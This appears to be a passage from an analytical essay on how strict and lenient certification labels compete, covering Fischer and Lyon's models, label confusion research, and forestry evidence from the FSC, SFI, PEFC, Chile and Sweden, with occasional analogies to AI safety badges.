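The campaign group sets the bar that maximises total improvement, while an industry association sets the one that maximises its members' total profit. In the wide-cost example, the campaign group's bar is 9 and the association's is 2.16. At the lower bar, firms gain almost twice as much in total from the label (0.20 against 0.11), but the industry improves by a third less.

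The association sets a lower bar than the campaign group because it considers what improvement costs firms, which the campaign group ignores. The association raises the bar until one more unit would add no more to the price than it costs the average firm that joins. In this example, that happens at about 0.32.

One effect gives the campaign group a reason to be more lenient than the association. The firms that leave when the bar rises were barely breaking even on the label, so the association loses almost no profit, but the campaign group loses all the improvements those firms were making. Fischer and Lyon prove (Proposition 1) that the campaign group still always sets the stricter standard if firms' costs follow a log-concave distribution. Many familiar single-peaked shapes satisfy this condition, including the bell curve, and so does an even spread. An industry with one cluster of low-cost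 firms and another of high-cost firms doesn't, so the proof doesn't cover it. Fischer and Lyon add that a government that cared about both profit and improvement would set a bar between the association's and the campaign group's.

The campaign group's bar is stricter than the association's, but it need not exclude any firms. In the example with similar costs, the association would set the bar at 1 and the campaign group at 1.58, and every firm would join in both cases. This helps explain why a campaign group may want a bar within reach of ordinary firms. WWF, a conservation group that helped found the FSC, rates certification schemes partly by whether most of an industry can meet them (WWF 2015). It values niche schemes that recognise the best practice, but it doesn't think they can change how most of a commodity is produced.

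*The institutional design of ecolabels* (Darnall, Ji and Potoski, 2020) compares the rules of 189 environmental labels, using surveys of their managers. The results mostly fit the model's ranking. Among labels run by industry associations, 44% required firms to keep improving over time, compared with 62% of those run by independent bodies such as campaign groups and 61% of government labels. Among industry labels, 49% required third-party audits, compared with 64% of independent labels and 68% of government labels. However, more industry labels than independent ones required firms to supply performance data (93% compared with 79%).

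This evidence about the height of the bar is indirect, because the survey asked whether a label had a given kind of rule, not how hard the rule was to meet. A label that requires a tiny improvement every year therefore counts the same as one that requires a large improvement. Managers of industry labels were also less likely to respond. Darnall and colleagues suspect that those with weak rules did not respond, in which case the true gap is wider than the survey found.

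Fish farming offers a more direct comparison. The Aquaculture Stewardship Council's standards grew out of WWF-convened talks that targeted the top 20% of producers. The Global Seafood Alliance's *Defined tiers could provide clearer framework* acknowledges that people generally consider those standards more demanding on environmental and social matters than the alliance's own scheme, Best Aquaculture Practices, although the alliance's scheme covers food safety more fully. A spokesman for the alliance said it would rather fill gaps across the industry than "chase that top 10 percent".

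### The case for starting low

Trellis' *How to Maximize the Performance of Ecolabels*, written for a business audience, argues for starting with an easier bar by comparing two imaginary labels. The strict label attracts five firms that each improve by 80 units, for a total of 400, while the lenient one attracts twenty firms that each improve by 40 units, for a total of 800.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on assuming that halving the bar quadruples membership. Halving the bar increases total improvement whenever membership more than doubles. In the model's wide-cost industry, cutting the bar from 20 to 10 raises the share of firms that join from 5% to 14% and total improvement from 1.04 to 1.40. Cutting it from 9 to 4.5 raises the share only from 16% to 28%, and total improvement falls to 1.25. So the argument supports lowering a bar that is already too high, or lowering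 the bar in an industry where firms are alike, but it doesn't show that a lower bar is better in general.

The article also argues that lowering the bar has little downside. The greenest companies may drop a label that no longer sets them apart, but they will keep behaving well, so the environment loses nothing. In Fischer and Lyon's model, by contrast, a firm that leaves stops improving. The article's claim holds only for firms that would have met the strict standard without the label, and the label deserves no credit for their effort. Firms that invested to earn the label may let some of that effort lapse. When the article compares totals, it credits the strict label with 80 units per firm, but when it considers losing the best firms, it assumes they would make the same effort without the label. These assumptions can both hold only if they apply to different firms.

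The other arguments for a bar most firms can meet are about what it makes possible later. Large buyers can insist on a label only if enough products carry it. US federal agencies must buy computers and appliances certified by Energy Star or by EPEAT, a label for electronics, and the government can require this because many certified products are available. Once many firms have joined, the scheme owner can raise the bar.

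The basic model doesn't include time, so it can't refute the case for starting with a low bar and raising it later. It does show that starting low is better only if something changes while the bar is low: firms learn to comply more cheaply, buyers come to pay more, or leaving the scheme becomes embarrassing. Without such a change, raising the bar from 2.16 to 9 in the wide-cost industry cuts membership from 43% to 16%, the same share that would have joined at 9 from the start. The early years bring 0.94 a year, compared with 1.40 under the stricter bar. If a government purchasing mandate doubled the premium buyers pay, the best bar would rise from 9 to 19.

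Growth in membership can also reduce the price premium. In the 2014 model, buyers pay the same for a given standard however many products meet it. In Fischer and Lyon's 2016 version, buyers differ in how much they care, so as more firms join, sellers have to win over less interested buyers and the price falls. Each firm then earns less from a lenient label that the whole industry joins. Which effect is larger probably depends on who the buyers are. A procurement office that needs a choice of suppliers values a label more when more firms join, but individual shoppers may not.

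Seafood buyers have already tried paying first and asking for improvement later. In a fishery improvement project, a fishery that can't yet meet a certification standard commits to a plan for getting better, and retailers may buy from it in the meantime. According to UC Davis' *Sustainability progress should precede seafood market access, researchers urge*, a 2015 study by Gabriel Sampson and colleagues found that retailers were already buying from two-thirds of the developing-country fisheries enrolled, which had made little progress in improving their management. A fishery that receives the premium before it does the work earns nothing more by doing it, which explains the lack of progress.

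Some projects did bring improvements, and one reduced the number of sea turtles caught by Ecuador's mahi-mahi fishery. The industry alliance's own improvement programme for fish farms has deadlines, and the alliance says it has removed producers that missed them. A scheme that starts with a low bar can therefore do better if it announces at the outset when the bar will rise and takes the label away from firms that don't keep up. The later discussion of labels with several levels covers how such timetables have worked.

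### What the model leaves out

Every firm in the model starts from the same place, so the standard requires the same improvement from each. *Environmental improvement of seafood through certification and ecolabelling* (2012) instead lets firms differ in how far they already comply. Its "pull-threshold" model assumes that producers above the bar have no reason to improve and producers far below it lack the money or the technology, so only those just below it improve. When the model was run with data on producers' compliance, a single bar improved the industry by at most 12.5%.

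Suppose a hundred firms have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each will improve by up to 20 points to earn a label. A bar at 80 leads the twenty firms between 60 and 80 to improve by an average of 10 points, for a total of 200. A bar at 50 also produces a total of 200. But if sixty of the firms are spread evenly between 30 and 50, a bar at 50 gains 600 points from them and a bar at 80 gains none. On this view, the best place for the bar is just above the largest cluster of firms, which a scheme owner can find by testing products, without knowing any firm's costs.

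Fischer and Lyon also assume that buyers know how strict a label is. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Rousillon observe that consumers are often unsure whether a label represents an easy standard or a difficult one. Darnall and colleagues cite a survey in which 40% of people in the United Kingdom didn't know exactly what the EU's flower-shaped environmental label meant. This confusion can reverse the case for a strict bar. Suppose buyers paid 2.3 for any label, whatever it required. In the wide-cost industry, a bar of 9 would still attract 16% of firms and bring a total of 1.40, while a bar of 2.1 would attract every firm and bring 2.1. A strict bar is worth setting only if buyers can tell that it is strict, so a scheme owner who sets one also has to spend money on informing them.

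In the model, the cost of proving compliance rises in proportion to the standard, so an easy label is cheap to certify. Auditors, however, often charge a minimum fee. If every firm in the wide-cost industry had to pay a fixed 0.3 for its audit, total improvement would fall by half at a bar of 1, from 0.59 to 0.29, but by only about a fifth at a bar of 9, from 1.40 to 1.10. A lenient label therefore needs cheap audits, which may not be possible for AI evaluations that require specialist testers.

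Treating the bar as a single number is another simplification, because a label can have many requirements. Michael Tlusty of the New England Aquarium says in Oceana's *What's certified sustainable seafood, and does it actually help the ocean* (2017) that some seafood audits contain as many as 230 questions, which together produce one yes-or-no result. A firm can meet 229 of those requirements easily and still refuse the label because of the remaining one. xAI's refusal of the copyright chapter in the EU's Code was a similar case. Before lowering the whole bar, a scheme owner could check whether one requirement is keeping firms out.

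Fischer and Lyon also acknowledge that their model assumes no firm enters or leaves the industry, no firm is large enough to influence prices, and demand for one label doesn't depend on what other labels offer. Their single-label results also leave out the possibility that a strict bar may lead to a rival label. They consider their findings testable, but say that a test would need a large database of labels and that researchers knew too little about labels to show how industry structure affects results. The lesson about the spread of costs therefore rests on reasoning and still needs evidence.

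The model also treats a unit of improvement as equally valuable whichever firm makes it. Figures for food commodities in *Codex Planetarius* (Clay 2024), a presentation by a WWF executive, suggest otherwise. The least efficient 10–20% of producers cause 60–80% of the environmental damage and supply only about 5% of the product. Clay concludes that voluntary standards don't move these producers, and proposes minimum standards for food in international trade, with a 1% fee on exports to help the worst performers meet them. Similarly, a tenth of the firms in the wide-cost example would refuse even the easiest label, because their costs are above 1 and the first unit of improvement never earns more than 1. If those firms did most of the harm, a high or a low bar could raise V and still leave most of the harm in place.

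## What a lenient rival does to a strict label

So far, each firm has had one label to accept or refuse. But anyone can start a label, and a strict bar leaves most of an industry without one. When costs differ widely, a bar of 9 shuts out 84% of firms, many of which would pay for an easier label. A trade association can supply one. Fischer and Lyon give an example from construction, where a coalition of industry groups attacked LEED, a nonprofit's green-building certificate, for restricting certain plastics and forest products, and promoted a weaker standard, Green Globes, instead. American timber companies did much the same a year after the FSC began.

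A lenient label also leaves room for a campaign group to add a stricter one. In the model, this order doesn't lower total improvement, because a campaign group enters only if it can increase the total. With widely spread costs, adding a strict label at 9 to an industry label at 2.16 raises total improvement from 0.94 to 1.40. When the strict label comes first and the industry label follows, the total can rise, fall or stay the same.

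### Why gains and losses can cancel

Fischer and Lyon work through the second sequence with costs spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1. When the strict label is the only one, 15.6% of firms adopt it. Once the industry association adds its own label, 8.4% of firms keep the strict one, 42.3% adopt the industry's and about half have neither.

Firms leave the strict label because the lenient one gives them a better alternative than no label. On its own, the strict label paid 2.30 for nine units of work, or 0.256 per unit. With a lenient label on offer, moving up from its 1.53 units to the strict label's nine pays only 1.37 more for 7.47 more units, or 0.184 per unit. Every firm with a cost per unit between 0.184 and 0.256 therefore switches to the lenient label.

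The association also lowers its bar, from the 2.16 it would choose alone to 1.53. (The paper's summary table lists 1.629, but the price beside it is consistent with 1.529.) The lowest-cost firms have gone to the strict label, which raises the average cost of the association's members from 0.32 to 0.40, so a lower bar suits them better.

Total improvement stays at 1.40. The 7.2% of firms that switch to the lenient label each cut their effort from 9 units to 1.53, which lowers the industry average by 0.54. Another 35.1%, which had no label before, now make 1.53 units of effort each, which raises it by 0.54.

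The match is exact for any lenient bar. The rival's bar splits the work from 0 to 9 into two stretches. The share of firms that complete a stretch is its premium per unit minus the lowest cost, 0.1. Multiplying that share by the length of the stretch gives its total improvement, which is the premium for the stretch minus 0.1 for each unit. The two stretches together always carry a premium of 2.30 for nine units, so the total improvement is always 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40.

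By the same formulas, however, firms' combined profit from labels doubles from 0.11 to 0.22 when the association enters. Fischer and Lyon also prove that an industry always earns more with both labels than with only its own, so an association has no reason to want the strict label gone.

### When a rival helps and when it harms

The newcomers to labelling have higher costs than the firms that switch, so whether the rival helps depends on how many firms there are at each end of the cost range. The middle row of the table is Fischer and Lyon's example. The other two rows use their formulas with the number of firms rising or falling linearly across the same range of costs.

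| Firms' costs | Strict bar, alone → with rival | Share with strict label | Rival's bar and share | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly high | 2.2 → 3.5 | 19% → 6% | 0.7, 36% | 0.40 → 0.48 |
| Evenly spread | 9 → 9 | 16% → 8% | 1.5, 42% | 1.40 → 1.40 |
| Mostly low | 10.2 → 9.3 | 25% → 14% | 1.8, 58% | 2.60 → 2.36 |

When most firms have high costs, a campaign group with the only label has to compromise on a bar of 2.2, which is easy for the few low-cost firms and still too hard for most others. Once the association offers a lenient label for the high-cost firms, the campaign group can ask more of the low-cost ones, and the total rises by 18%. When most firms have low costs, a quarter of the industry is already doing a lot to meet the strict label. The lenient label mainly gives those firms a way to do less, and the total falls by 9%.

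The table also shows when a campaign group should tighten its bar in response to a rival. The rival draws away the strict label's highest-cost members, which moves its cutoff down to firms with lower costs. If few firms are near the new cutoff, the group can raise its bar without losing many members. If many are, it loosens the bar, because a slightly lower one wins back many firms.

Fischer and Lyon's simulations, which use hump-shaped cost distributions, show the same pattern. With their standard premium curve and a narrow spread of costs, competition increased total improvement only when a few firms had low costs and most had high ones. It reduced the total when most firms had low costs and a few had high ones, and also when costs clustered around the middle. The total fell whenever the campaign group lowered its bar, but when the group raised it, the total rose in some runs and fell in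 others.

A lenient rival does more damage to a strict label when firms' costs are similar. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every firm's cost is 0.5. A campaign group with no rival could set the bar at 2.5, and every firm would join, though joining would barely be worth it. An association would then offer a bar of 1, the most profitable level for a firm with that cost. Every firm would switch, total improvement would drop from 2.5 to 1, and no stricter bar could win any of them back. When costs are widely spread, the two labels attract mostly different firms, so the damage is smaller.

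The effect of a lenient rival also depends on what buyers will pay for. In the simulations with costs bunched around the middle, when buyers paid mostly for the first few units of strictness, the rival cut the strict label's share from 80% to 20%, and total improvement dropped sharply. When buyers kept paying for each further unit, the strict label's share fell from 16% to 5%, but total improvement rose, because the strict label had been reaching only a few low-cost firms and the rival recruited from the much larger group with higher costs.

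Fischer and Lyon suggest that an industry may pass through these cases in order. At first a few specialists have low costs, and a second label helps. As other firms learn, costs bunch together and then become mostly low, and the second label does harm. They conclude that merging labels over time may be better than starting with one. Nobody has measured costs across AI developers, so it isn't clear which stage AI has reached.

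The model also assumes many small firms that take prices as given. *Competing eco-labels and product market competition* (Li, 2016) considers two firms that each take the other's choices into account. If both took the same label, they would sell identical products and compete away their profits, so only one takes a label. The association then has a reason to make its label strict, because price competition is weaker when the products differ more. If the cost of each unit rises fast enough with quality, the association sets the same bar that a campaign group would have set alone, and total improvement doesn't change. An industry label therefore need not be the lenient one when a few large firms dominate the market.

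### When buyers cannot tell the labels apart

All of this assumes that buyers know how strict each label is. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) drops that assumption and shows that seeing a label on a product can then make buyers suspect that the label is easy to get.

Suppose a parent is choosing a homework chatbot and knows nothing about the product or its safety badge. The chatbot's safety and the badge's bar each lie between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely, so the parent's best guess for both is 1/2. The badge shows that the chatbot's safety is at least as high as the bar. Across all combinations where that is true, the average safety is 2/3 and the average bar is 1/3, so the parent should think better of the chatbot and worse of the badge. If the parent knew the bar, a badge would raise the estimate of safety to 3/4 on average.

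The loss is greatest for a company with a bad reputation. If a vendor known for careless products displays a safety badge, buyers will mostly conclude that the badge is easy to get. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would have him as a member. When buyers don't know the standard, a label is least useful to a company that has improved and needs to prove it, which is the company it should help most.

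When buyers can't rank the labels, adding more makes each one less informative, because any label shows only that the product met the easiest standard. By the paper's formulas, a badge raises the estimate of safety from 0.50 to 0.67 when there is one label, but only to 0.58 when there are four and 0.54 when there are ten. The estimate for a product with no badge falls to 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08 respectively, since it must have failed every standard. Companies then feel forced to pay for certificates that give buyers almost no information.

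Companies can also exploit the confusion. A firm with a poor reputation gains by choosing the same label as a respected firm, which then gains by switching to a different label, even one that is easier to earn. Buyers who judge a label by which firms use it will therefore often be misled.

Harbaugh and colleagues treat each product's quality as fixed, so their model doesn't show how confusion affects firms' effort. They also think it fits shoppers better than business buyers, who have more reason to find out what a standard requires. A bank buying an AI system for thousands of staff can read the standard, but a parent probably won't.

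If buyers instead assume all labels are equally strict, the firm with the strict label can charge more than its rival, but not enough to cover its extra costs. Sales move to the middling product, and even a campaign group has some reason to lower its bar.

*But What Does it Mean?* (Heyes, Kapur and colleagues, 2018) shows that making labels easier to look up can backfire. In its model, one firm has a strict label, another has a lenient one, and a third sells an unlabelled product. Buyers can spend effort to learn which label is which, and those who care most do so. If learning is hard, the lenient firm charges the same price as the strict one and gets half of the buyers who choose a label without knowing which is which.

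When learning becomes slightly easier, more buyers find out which label is strict, and the strict firm can raise its price to these loyal customers. The lenient firm copies the new price, and some buyers who cared only a little stop buying labelled products. By the paper's formulas, for every buyer the strict firm gains, the lenient firm loses three, and the other two buy the unlabelled product. Total environmental quality falls unless the strict standard is more than three times as demanding as the lenient one, and the model assumes the two are much closer than that. If learning becomes easy enough, though, copying is no longer profitable. The two prices then differ, so everyone can tell which label is strict, and every buyer chooses a labelled product.

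### Whether real buyers notice

Surveys suggest that labels do confuse people. Heyes and colleagues cite a 2014 US survey in which 55% of people believed that "organic" meat came from animals that had spent time outdoors, which the label didn't guarantee. In an older Dutch study, the share of people who adequately understood a label they recognised ranged from 9% to 91%, depending on the label.

*Transparency of carbon-neutral labels* (Ozdemir-Oluk, 2026) tested whether buyers reward a more demanding version of a claim when the label spells it out. In an online survey, 1,339 tea drinkers in the UK chose between boxes of tea. A company can become carbon neutral by cutting its own emissions or by paying for offsets such as tree planting, which experts regard as a last resort. Participants would pay £0.55 more for a box with a plain carbon-neutral label than for one without it. Compared with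 the plain label, they would pay £0.03 less when the label disclosed 95% offsets and 5% cuts, and £0.23 less when it disclosed an even split. Both differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign that people would pay extra for real cuts. The result was the same among people who understood offsetting.

Each participant saw only one version of the label, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a strict and a lenient label appear side by side. Evidence on that is mixed. Ozdemir-Oluk cites a German coffee experiment by Bek, in which people who saw both kinds of claim would pay 66% more for cuts than for offsets. In another German experiment, on the choice of parcel shipping, Roemer and colleagues found that people valued the two about equally.

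Murphy-Schmehl (2024), in *Standard Uncertainty in Socially Responsible Labeling Schemes*, ran a closer test of the Groucho model in a laboratory market at Lehigh University. Students acted as buyers and sellers, and each product did a hidden amount of harm to a third student. In half of the sessions, buyers knew how strict the label was. Sellers used the label most when the standard was strict and buyers knew it, as the theory predicts. But average prices were almost the same in both conditions (18.4 and 19.0 points), and total welfare was slightly higher when buyers didn't know the standard, contrary to the study's hypothesis. This is weak evidence either way, because it comes from an undergraduate thesis with 108 participants and six of ten planned sessions complete.

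### What the owner of a strict scheme can do

The strict scheme's simplest reply is to keep its bar unchanged. In the evenly spread example, it then loses nearly half its members, and nothing changes for the industry as a whole. A scheme that depends on licence fees may not be able to afford that loss. Lowering the bar wins back some members and is the best reply when most firms have low costs, but total improvement still stays below what the strict label achieved alone.

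A scheme can also offer an easier label of its own. *Label Battles* (Poret, 2016) describes how Fairtrade did this. In 2007 Unilever chose to certify its Lipton tea with the Rainforest Alliance, which didn't require a guaranteed minimum price for farmers, instead of Fairtrade. Large chocolate makers were also attracted to less demanding labels. Fairtrade then created a second logo for products in which only one ingredient, such as cocoa, met its rules. The original logo requires certification of every ingredient that can be certified. Nine companies, including Mars, signed up at the launch in 2014. The risk was that chocolate makers would stop buying fair-trade sugar, nuts and vanilla, and that shoppers would confuse the two logos and trust the original less.

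Poret models two rival campaign groups, one that cares mostly about strictness and one that cares mostly about volume. Competition makes the stricter group lower its bar, but average quality, weighted by sales, goes up. The two can coexist only if their priorities are very different, so a strict scheme whose priorities move closer to its rival's risks losing its place in the market.

The scheme owner can instead spend money on informing buyers. Harbaugh and colleagues favour "look for the label" campaigns, because once shoppers expect one particular label, they think less of a product without it, whatever other labels it carries. This works even if shoppers don't know exactly what the label requires. They also suggest publishing a clear ranking of labels, or awarding several ranked levels within one scheme. *Tier count in traffic-light eco-labels* (2026) warns that an extra level can make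 a label more informative and still leave buyers worse off near the new cutoff. *Can a meta sustainability label facilitate more sustainable consumer choices* (Torma, 2023) discusses adding one label above the existing ones. Somebody trusted by all sides would have to run it, and shoppers would have one more logo to learn.

A respected company that adopts a label early makes it more credible for everyone who follows, including companies with poor reputations. Since the later firms benefit more, the respected company has a reason to wait, and the scheme owner may have to offer it something to go first, such as lower fees.

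A campaign group could also accept a less demanding label that is more likely to become the one buyers expect. Harbaugh and colleagues think this may be the wiser choice when there are already many labels. The group gives up strictness for clarity, and clarity is all that is at stake in their model. Fischer and Lyon's results show what could be lost by giving up strictness when buyers understand labels and most firms could have met the stricter bar.

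Finally, the scheme owner can ask a government to require one label or block the industry's label. A mandatory label prevents firms from choosing whichever one makes them look best. But Fischer and Lyon note that officials would need to know a lot about buyers, costs and production to tell a harmful rival from a useful one, and that firms lose profit whenever a government blocks their label. If a government mistakenly blocked the industry's label where most firms have high costs, most certified firms would lose the label they hold.

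## Forestry: a strict label and the industry's answer to it

The FSC has had competitors for nearly all of its life, so forestry has one of the longest records of strict and lenient labels sharing a market. The American Forest & Paper Association, the trade body of the US timber and paper industry, answered it with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), and SFI (2024) counts its anniversaries from 1995. In 1999, European forest-industry associations founded the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) as a more flexible alternative to the FSC, according to Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*

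The FSC's principles and their 57 criteria are a minimum everywhere. Under PEFC, national bodies write their own standards, and PEFC endorses those that meet its benchmark. It has endorsed SFI and CERTFOR, a scheme that Chile's timber industry helped to create. Dröge and colleagues warn that this approach can produce weaker requirements that reflect what a country's industry already does. PEFC's international members include large timber and paper companies such as Weyerhaeuser, Stora Enso and UPM, and its assembly has no equivalent of the FSC's three equal chambers.

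The table uses figures for 2025 from FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) and PEFC (2025).

| Scheme | Certified forest (million hectares) |
|---|---|
| FSC | 171.4 |
| PEFC, all national schemes together | 296.0 |
| SFI (counted within PEFC) | 144.9 |
| Chile, where PEFC endorses CERTFOR (counted within PEFC) | 1.8 |

PEFC covers 1.7 times as much forest as the FSC, but almost half of PEFC's area comes from SFI, and 80% of SFI's land is in Canada. Without SFI, PEFC would cover 151 million hectares, less than the FSC. The PEFC and FSC totals can't be added together because many forests have both labels, about 1.8% of the world's forest in 2019 by Dröge and colleagues' count.

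The FSC covered more than 200 million hectares that year. It has since lost its forests in Russia and Belarus, where it suspended certificates after the invasion of Ukraine. PEFC also suspended its Russian certificates, but gains elsewhere made up for the loss (Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection*, 2026). In 2025 the FSC's area grew by 7.4%, while PEFC's shrank by 1.2 million hectares, according to Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World’s Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* (2026).

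### Did the rivals race to the bottom?

When schemes compete for members, each may loosen its rules to attract them, which critics call a race to the bottom. But if campaigners keep comparing the schemes in public, they may embarrass the weaker one into catching up. Researchers tested both ideas by comparing the written standards of SFI and the FSC's US branch on 48 social and environmental issues between 2008 and 2016.

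The researchers first recorded whether each standard covered an issue at all. Then they scored how much choice it left to the company. A rule counted as flexible if the company could apply it at its own discretion, somewhat prescriptive if it made a plan or procedure compulsory, and most prescriptive if it set a compulsory limit on what happens in the forest, such as a maximum size for clear-cuts. As a third measure of strictness, they compared the limits themselves issue by issue, for example how large a clear-cut each standard allowed.

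For example, the FSC banned turning forest into other kinds of land except in small areas with a clear long-term conservation benefit, while SFI had no specific policy. The FSC also required a written commitment to follow the law on wages and pay prevailing rates, while SFI required training on wage rules.

Both schemes rewrote their standards in 2010, with these results:

| Change in 2010 | Number of issues | Examples |
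|---|---|---|
| Neither scheme changed | 21 | |
| The scheme that was already stricter on the issue pulled further ahead | 18 | Clear-cuts, soil, species at risk |
| The stricter scheme tightened and the other loosened | 3 | Old-growth forest, worker training |
| Both tightened, and the gap stayed the same | 3 | Carbon, management plans |
| The FSC tightened where SFI had been stricter | 1 | Continual improvement |
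| The FSC loosened and moved closer to SFI | 2 | Benefits to local communities, land tenure |

The two schemes never both loosened their rules on the same issue, so there was no race to the bottom. They didn't converge much either. The FSC was stricter on 16 of the 18 issues in the second row, most of them ecological. SFI was stricter on the other two, making full use of felled trees and educating the public.

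These two issues show where an industry label tends to be tough. A company earns more by wasting less of each tree and benefits from trained workers, so many firms would reduce waste and train workers without a label. Public education and rules about how a logged hillside looks from the road protect the whole industry's reputation. A company has little reason to pay for that alone, but every company gains if all of them have to contribute. A trade association can therefore write a long and quite prescriptive standard that costs its members little, and buyers who compare standards by the number of requirements may not notice the low cost.

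In 2015 SFI tightened its rules on plantations, chemicals and logging on tribal land, three issues where the FSC had been stricter, while the FSC's rules stayed the same. The change was small, but these rules probably cost companies money, so SFI doesn't tighten only where it is cheap. It is hard to say whether competition from the FSC caused the change, because there is no comparable market in which SFI operated alone.

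The gap was narrower internationally. From 2008 to 2015, PEFC's benchmark added requirements slightly faster than the FSC's principles and criteria did, mainly on indigenous rights and labour, and came to cover a similar range of issues. The FSC remained more prescriptive on social issues and much more prescriptive on ecological ones.

This helps to explain why other researchers have seen a ratchet, in which the industry schemes move up towards the strict one. Dröge and colleagues cite Overdevest's 2010 work as evidence of some convergence between the FSC and PEFC. Comparing a few prominent issues, or checking only whether a standard mentions them, tends to show convergence, but scoring 48 issues by how much they bind the company shows that in the United States both standards became stricter and the gap mostly widened.

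Gulbrandsen (2005), in *Sustainable Forestry in Sweden*, compared the Swedish FSC standard with its competitor, a scheme dominated by forest owners, and found that competition for support had made the two more alike. But the owners' scheme had not changed its decision-making to reduce their influence, and Gulbrandsen judged that the FSC had the greater capacity to protect the environment. Owners who control a scheme can also reverse its concessions once the pressure eases.

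Models that give each label a single number for strictness leave out much of this. Each of the American schemes was stricter than the other on some issues, and both could truthfully tell buyers they had raised their standards.

### Chile: three schemes with the same ban

Chile offers the best direct comparison of how a strict label and an industry one affect forests. By the end of the twentieth century, the main cause of deforestation there was companies replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. As US retailers began to ask for better-managed timber, the forestry trade association and several semi-official agencies developed CERTFOR. The two largest companies, Arauco and CMPC, chose it for most of their subsidiaries. Some other companies joined the FSC.

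Environmental groups thought CERTFOR too weak. In 2002 one of them, ForestEthics, ran advertisements in the *New York Times* urging Americans to buy only FSC-certified Chilean timber. The retailer Home Depot then brought the two sides together, and in 2003 Arauco and CMPC agreed to a moratorium on clearing natural forest on their own land. A third company joined in 2007, by which time the members owned 64% of Chile's plantations.

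Heilmayr and Lambin (2016) compared the three schemes in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*. They used maps of land use in 1986, 2001 and 2011 to calculate how fast plantations replaced natural forest on each property owned by a forestry company, before and after the schemes began. They then matched properties in a scheme with properties outside it that had similar features, such as soil, location and likely profit from plantations, and compared how much the rate had changed in each group. This method removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, such as one always having cleared less forest than another.

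Every row below except the last covers properties in only one scheme. Heilmayr gave the percentages in an interview with Mongabay, an environmental news site.

| Scheme | Change in share of natural forest converted each year (percentage points) | Reduction in conversion |
|---|---|---|
| FSC | −0.87 (±0.37) | 43% |
| Moratorium | −0.51 (±0.30) | 20% |
| CERTFOR | No significant change | 16% |
| Any of the three, including overlaps | −0.34 (±0.29) | About 14% |

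Dröge and colleagues report 13% as the FSC's effect in Chile, but that is close to the figure for all three schemes combined. In direct comparisons, FSC and moratorium properties both reduced conversion more than CERTFOR properties did. FSC properties also reduced it more than moratorium properties, but that result was less certain because the difference weakened when the researchers allowed for similarities between neighbouring properties.

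All three schemes banned the conversion of natural forest in similar terms and called for outside monitoring. They were therefore almost equally strict on the outcome that Heilmayr and Lambin measured, and the table shouldn't be read as a ranking by strictness. The FSC had one extra rule, which restricted certificates for plantations that had replaced natural forest, with 1994 as the cutoff. This rule could have kept out companies with a bad record, and the FSC's properties had lower conversion rates than the others before certification. The researchers' method corrects for that history, but it can't correct for a company that had already decided to stop clearing and joined the FSC as a result.

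Heilmayr and Lambin point to a different explanation. Nearly all the companies that the FSC certified in its first five years in Chile had worked with environmental groups to write its Chilean standard, while CERTFOR had left those groups out. With only three schemes to compare, they don't claim that collaboration caused the difference. Still, the two labels had different results even though their written bans were almost the same.

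All three schemes fell well short of their goal of ending conversion altogether. Together they saved about 3,800 hectares of natural forest, while companies converted 124,000 hectares between 1986 and 2011 on the properties studied. Part of the shortfall is an artefact, since the second period starts in 2001, before some properties joined. Belonging to more than one scheme didn't help, and in several comparisons those properties did worse than properties in only one.

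The percentages allow a rough test of whether a lenient label's wider reach makes up for its smaller effect. PEFC covers 1.7 times as much forest as the FSC, so its schemes would match the FSC's total effect if their effect per hectare were 58% as large. In Chile, CERTFOR's estimated reduction was 37% of the FSC's, which would give the industry schemes about two-thirds of the FSC's total. This is only an illustration, because CERTFOR's true effect may be zero and Chilean companies were clearing forest fast. A label can't prevent clearing that nobody intended, so the ratio may be very different in Canada, where SFI has most of its land.

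CERTFOR may also have improved because the FSC existed. Early outside reviews found that it gave natural forest weak protection, but its final standard for plantations clearly limited conversion. Then Arauco and CMPC, which had backed CERTFOR as an alternative to the FSC, sought FSC certification as well. Tricallotis, who interviewed 72 people in 2013 and 2014 for *Evaluating native and plantation forest certification schemes in Chile*, attributes the move to pressure from international markets. In this account, CERTFOR began to change company practice and the FSC deepened those changes, taking companies beyond what the law required.

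Companies told Tricallotis that certification raised their costs and earned no higher price, but helped them keep or gain access to markets. Because the benefit was market access, firms could move from the lenient label to the strict one, although the models predict the opposite. Campaigners in Chile had threatened the sales of companies that held only the lenient label, which made that label worth much less. A lenient label can therefore be a step towards a strict one, but in this case the move took pressure from campaigners.

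### Sweden: two labels that had become nearly the same

Researchers found no measurable improvement from either label in Sweden. The FSC started there in 1998, and private forest owners launched the PEFC scheme in 2000. By the 2010s, each covered about half of the country's productive forest, and some forests were in both.

Sweden is a good place to look for an effect because forest owners must notify the Swedish Forest Agency before they fell trees, and the agency inspects a random sample of plots before and after. Its inspectors measure areas the law requires owners to leave alone, such as sensitive habitats, strips beside streams, and old or unusual trees. The records don't show who is certified, so the researchers phoned owners to ask. This gave them 763 plots from 1999 to 2011, 247 of them certified at the time of felling.

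Owners damaged protected areas on 62% of the certified plots and 66% of the uncertified ones. The small gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for region, year and the characteristics of the owner and the land. They found much the same in a second set of 1,065 plots, where inspectors had counted the living trees and tall stumps left standing five to seven years after felling. Both labels require at least 10 trees and 3 stumps per hectare. About two-thirds of certified plots had too few trees and 79% had too few stumps. In a third survey, certified owners set aside 9.6% of their forest for conservation and uncertified owners 7.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The labels require 5%, which the average uncertified owner already exceeded.

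These results don't show whether a strict label works better than a lenient one. The researchers found no difference between the labels, but by the time of the study the FSC and PEFC standards in Sweden were very similar, and much of what they required repeated the Swedish Forestry Act. A stricter standard might have done more, or owners might have ignored that one too, given how many certified plots fell short of the existing rules. A later section covers whether auditors catch such failures.

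The study also covers only small private owners, because all the large companies had FSC certificates and there were no uncertified ones to compare them with. The sample is small enough that an improvement of up to about eight percentage points in the share of damaged plots could have gone undetected.

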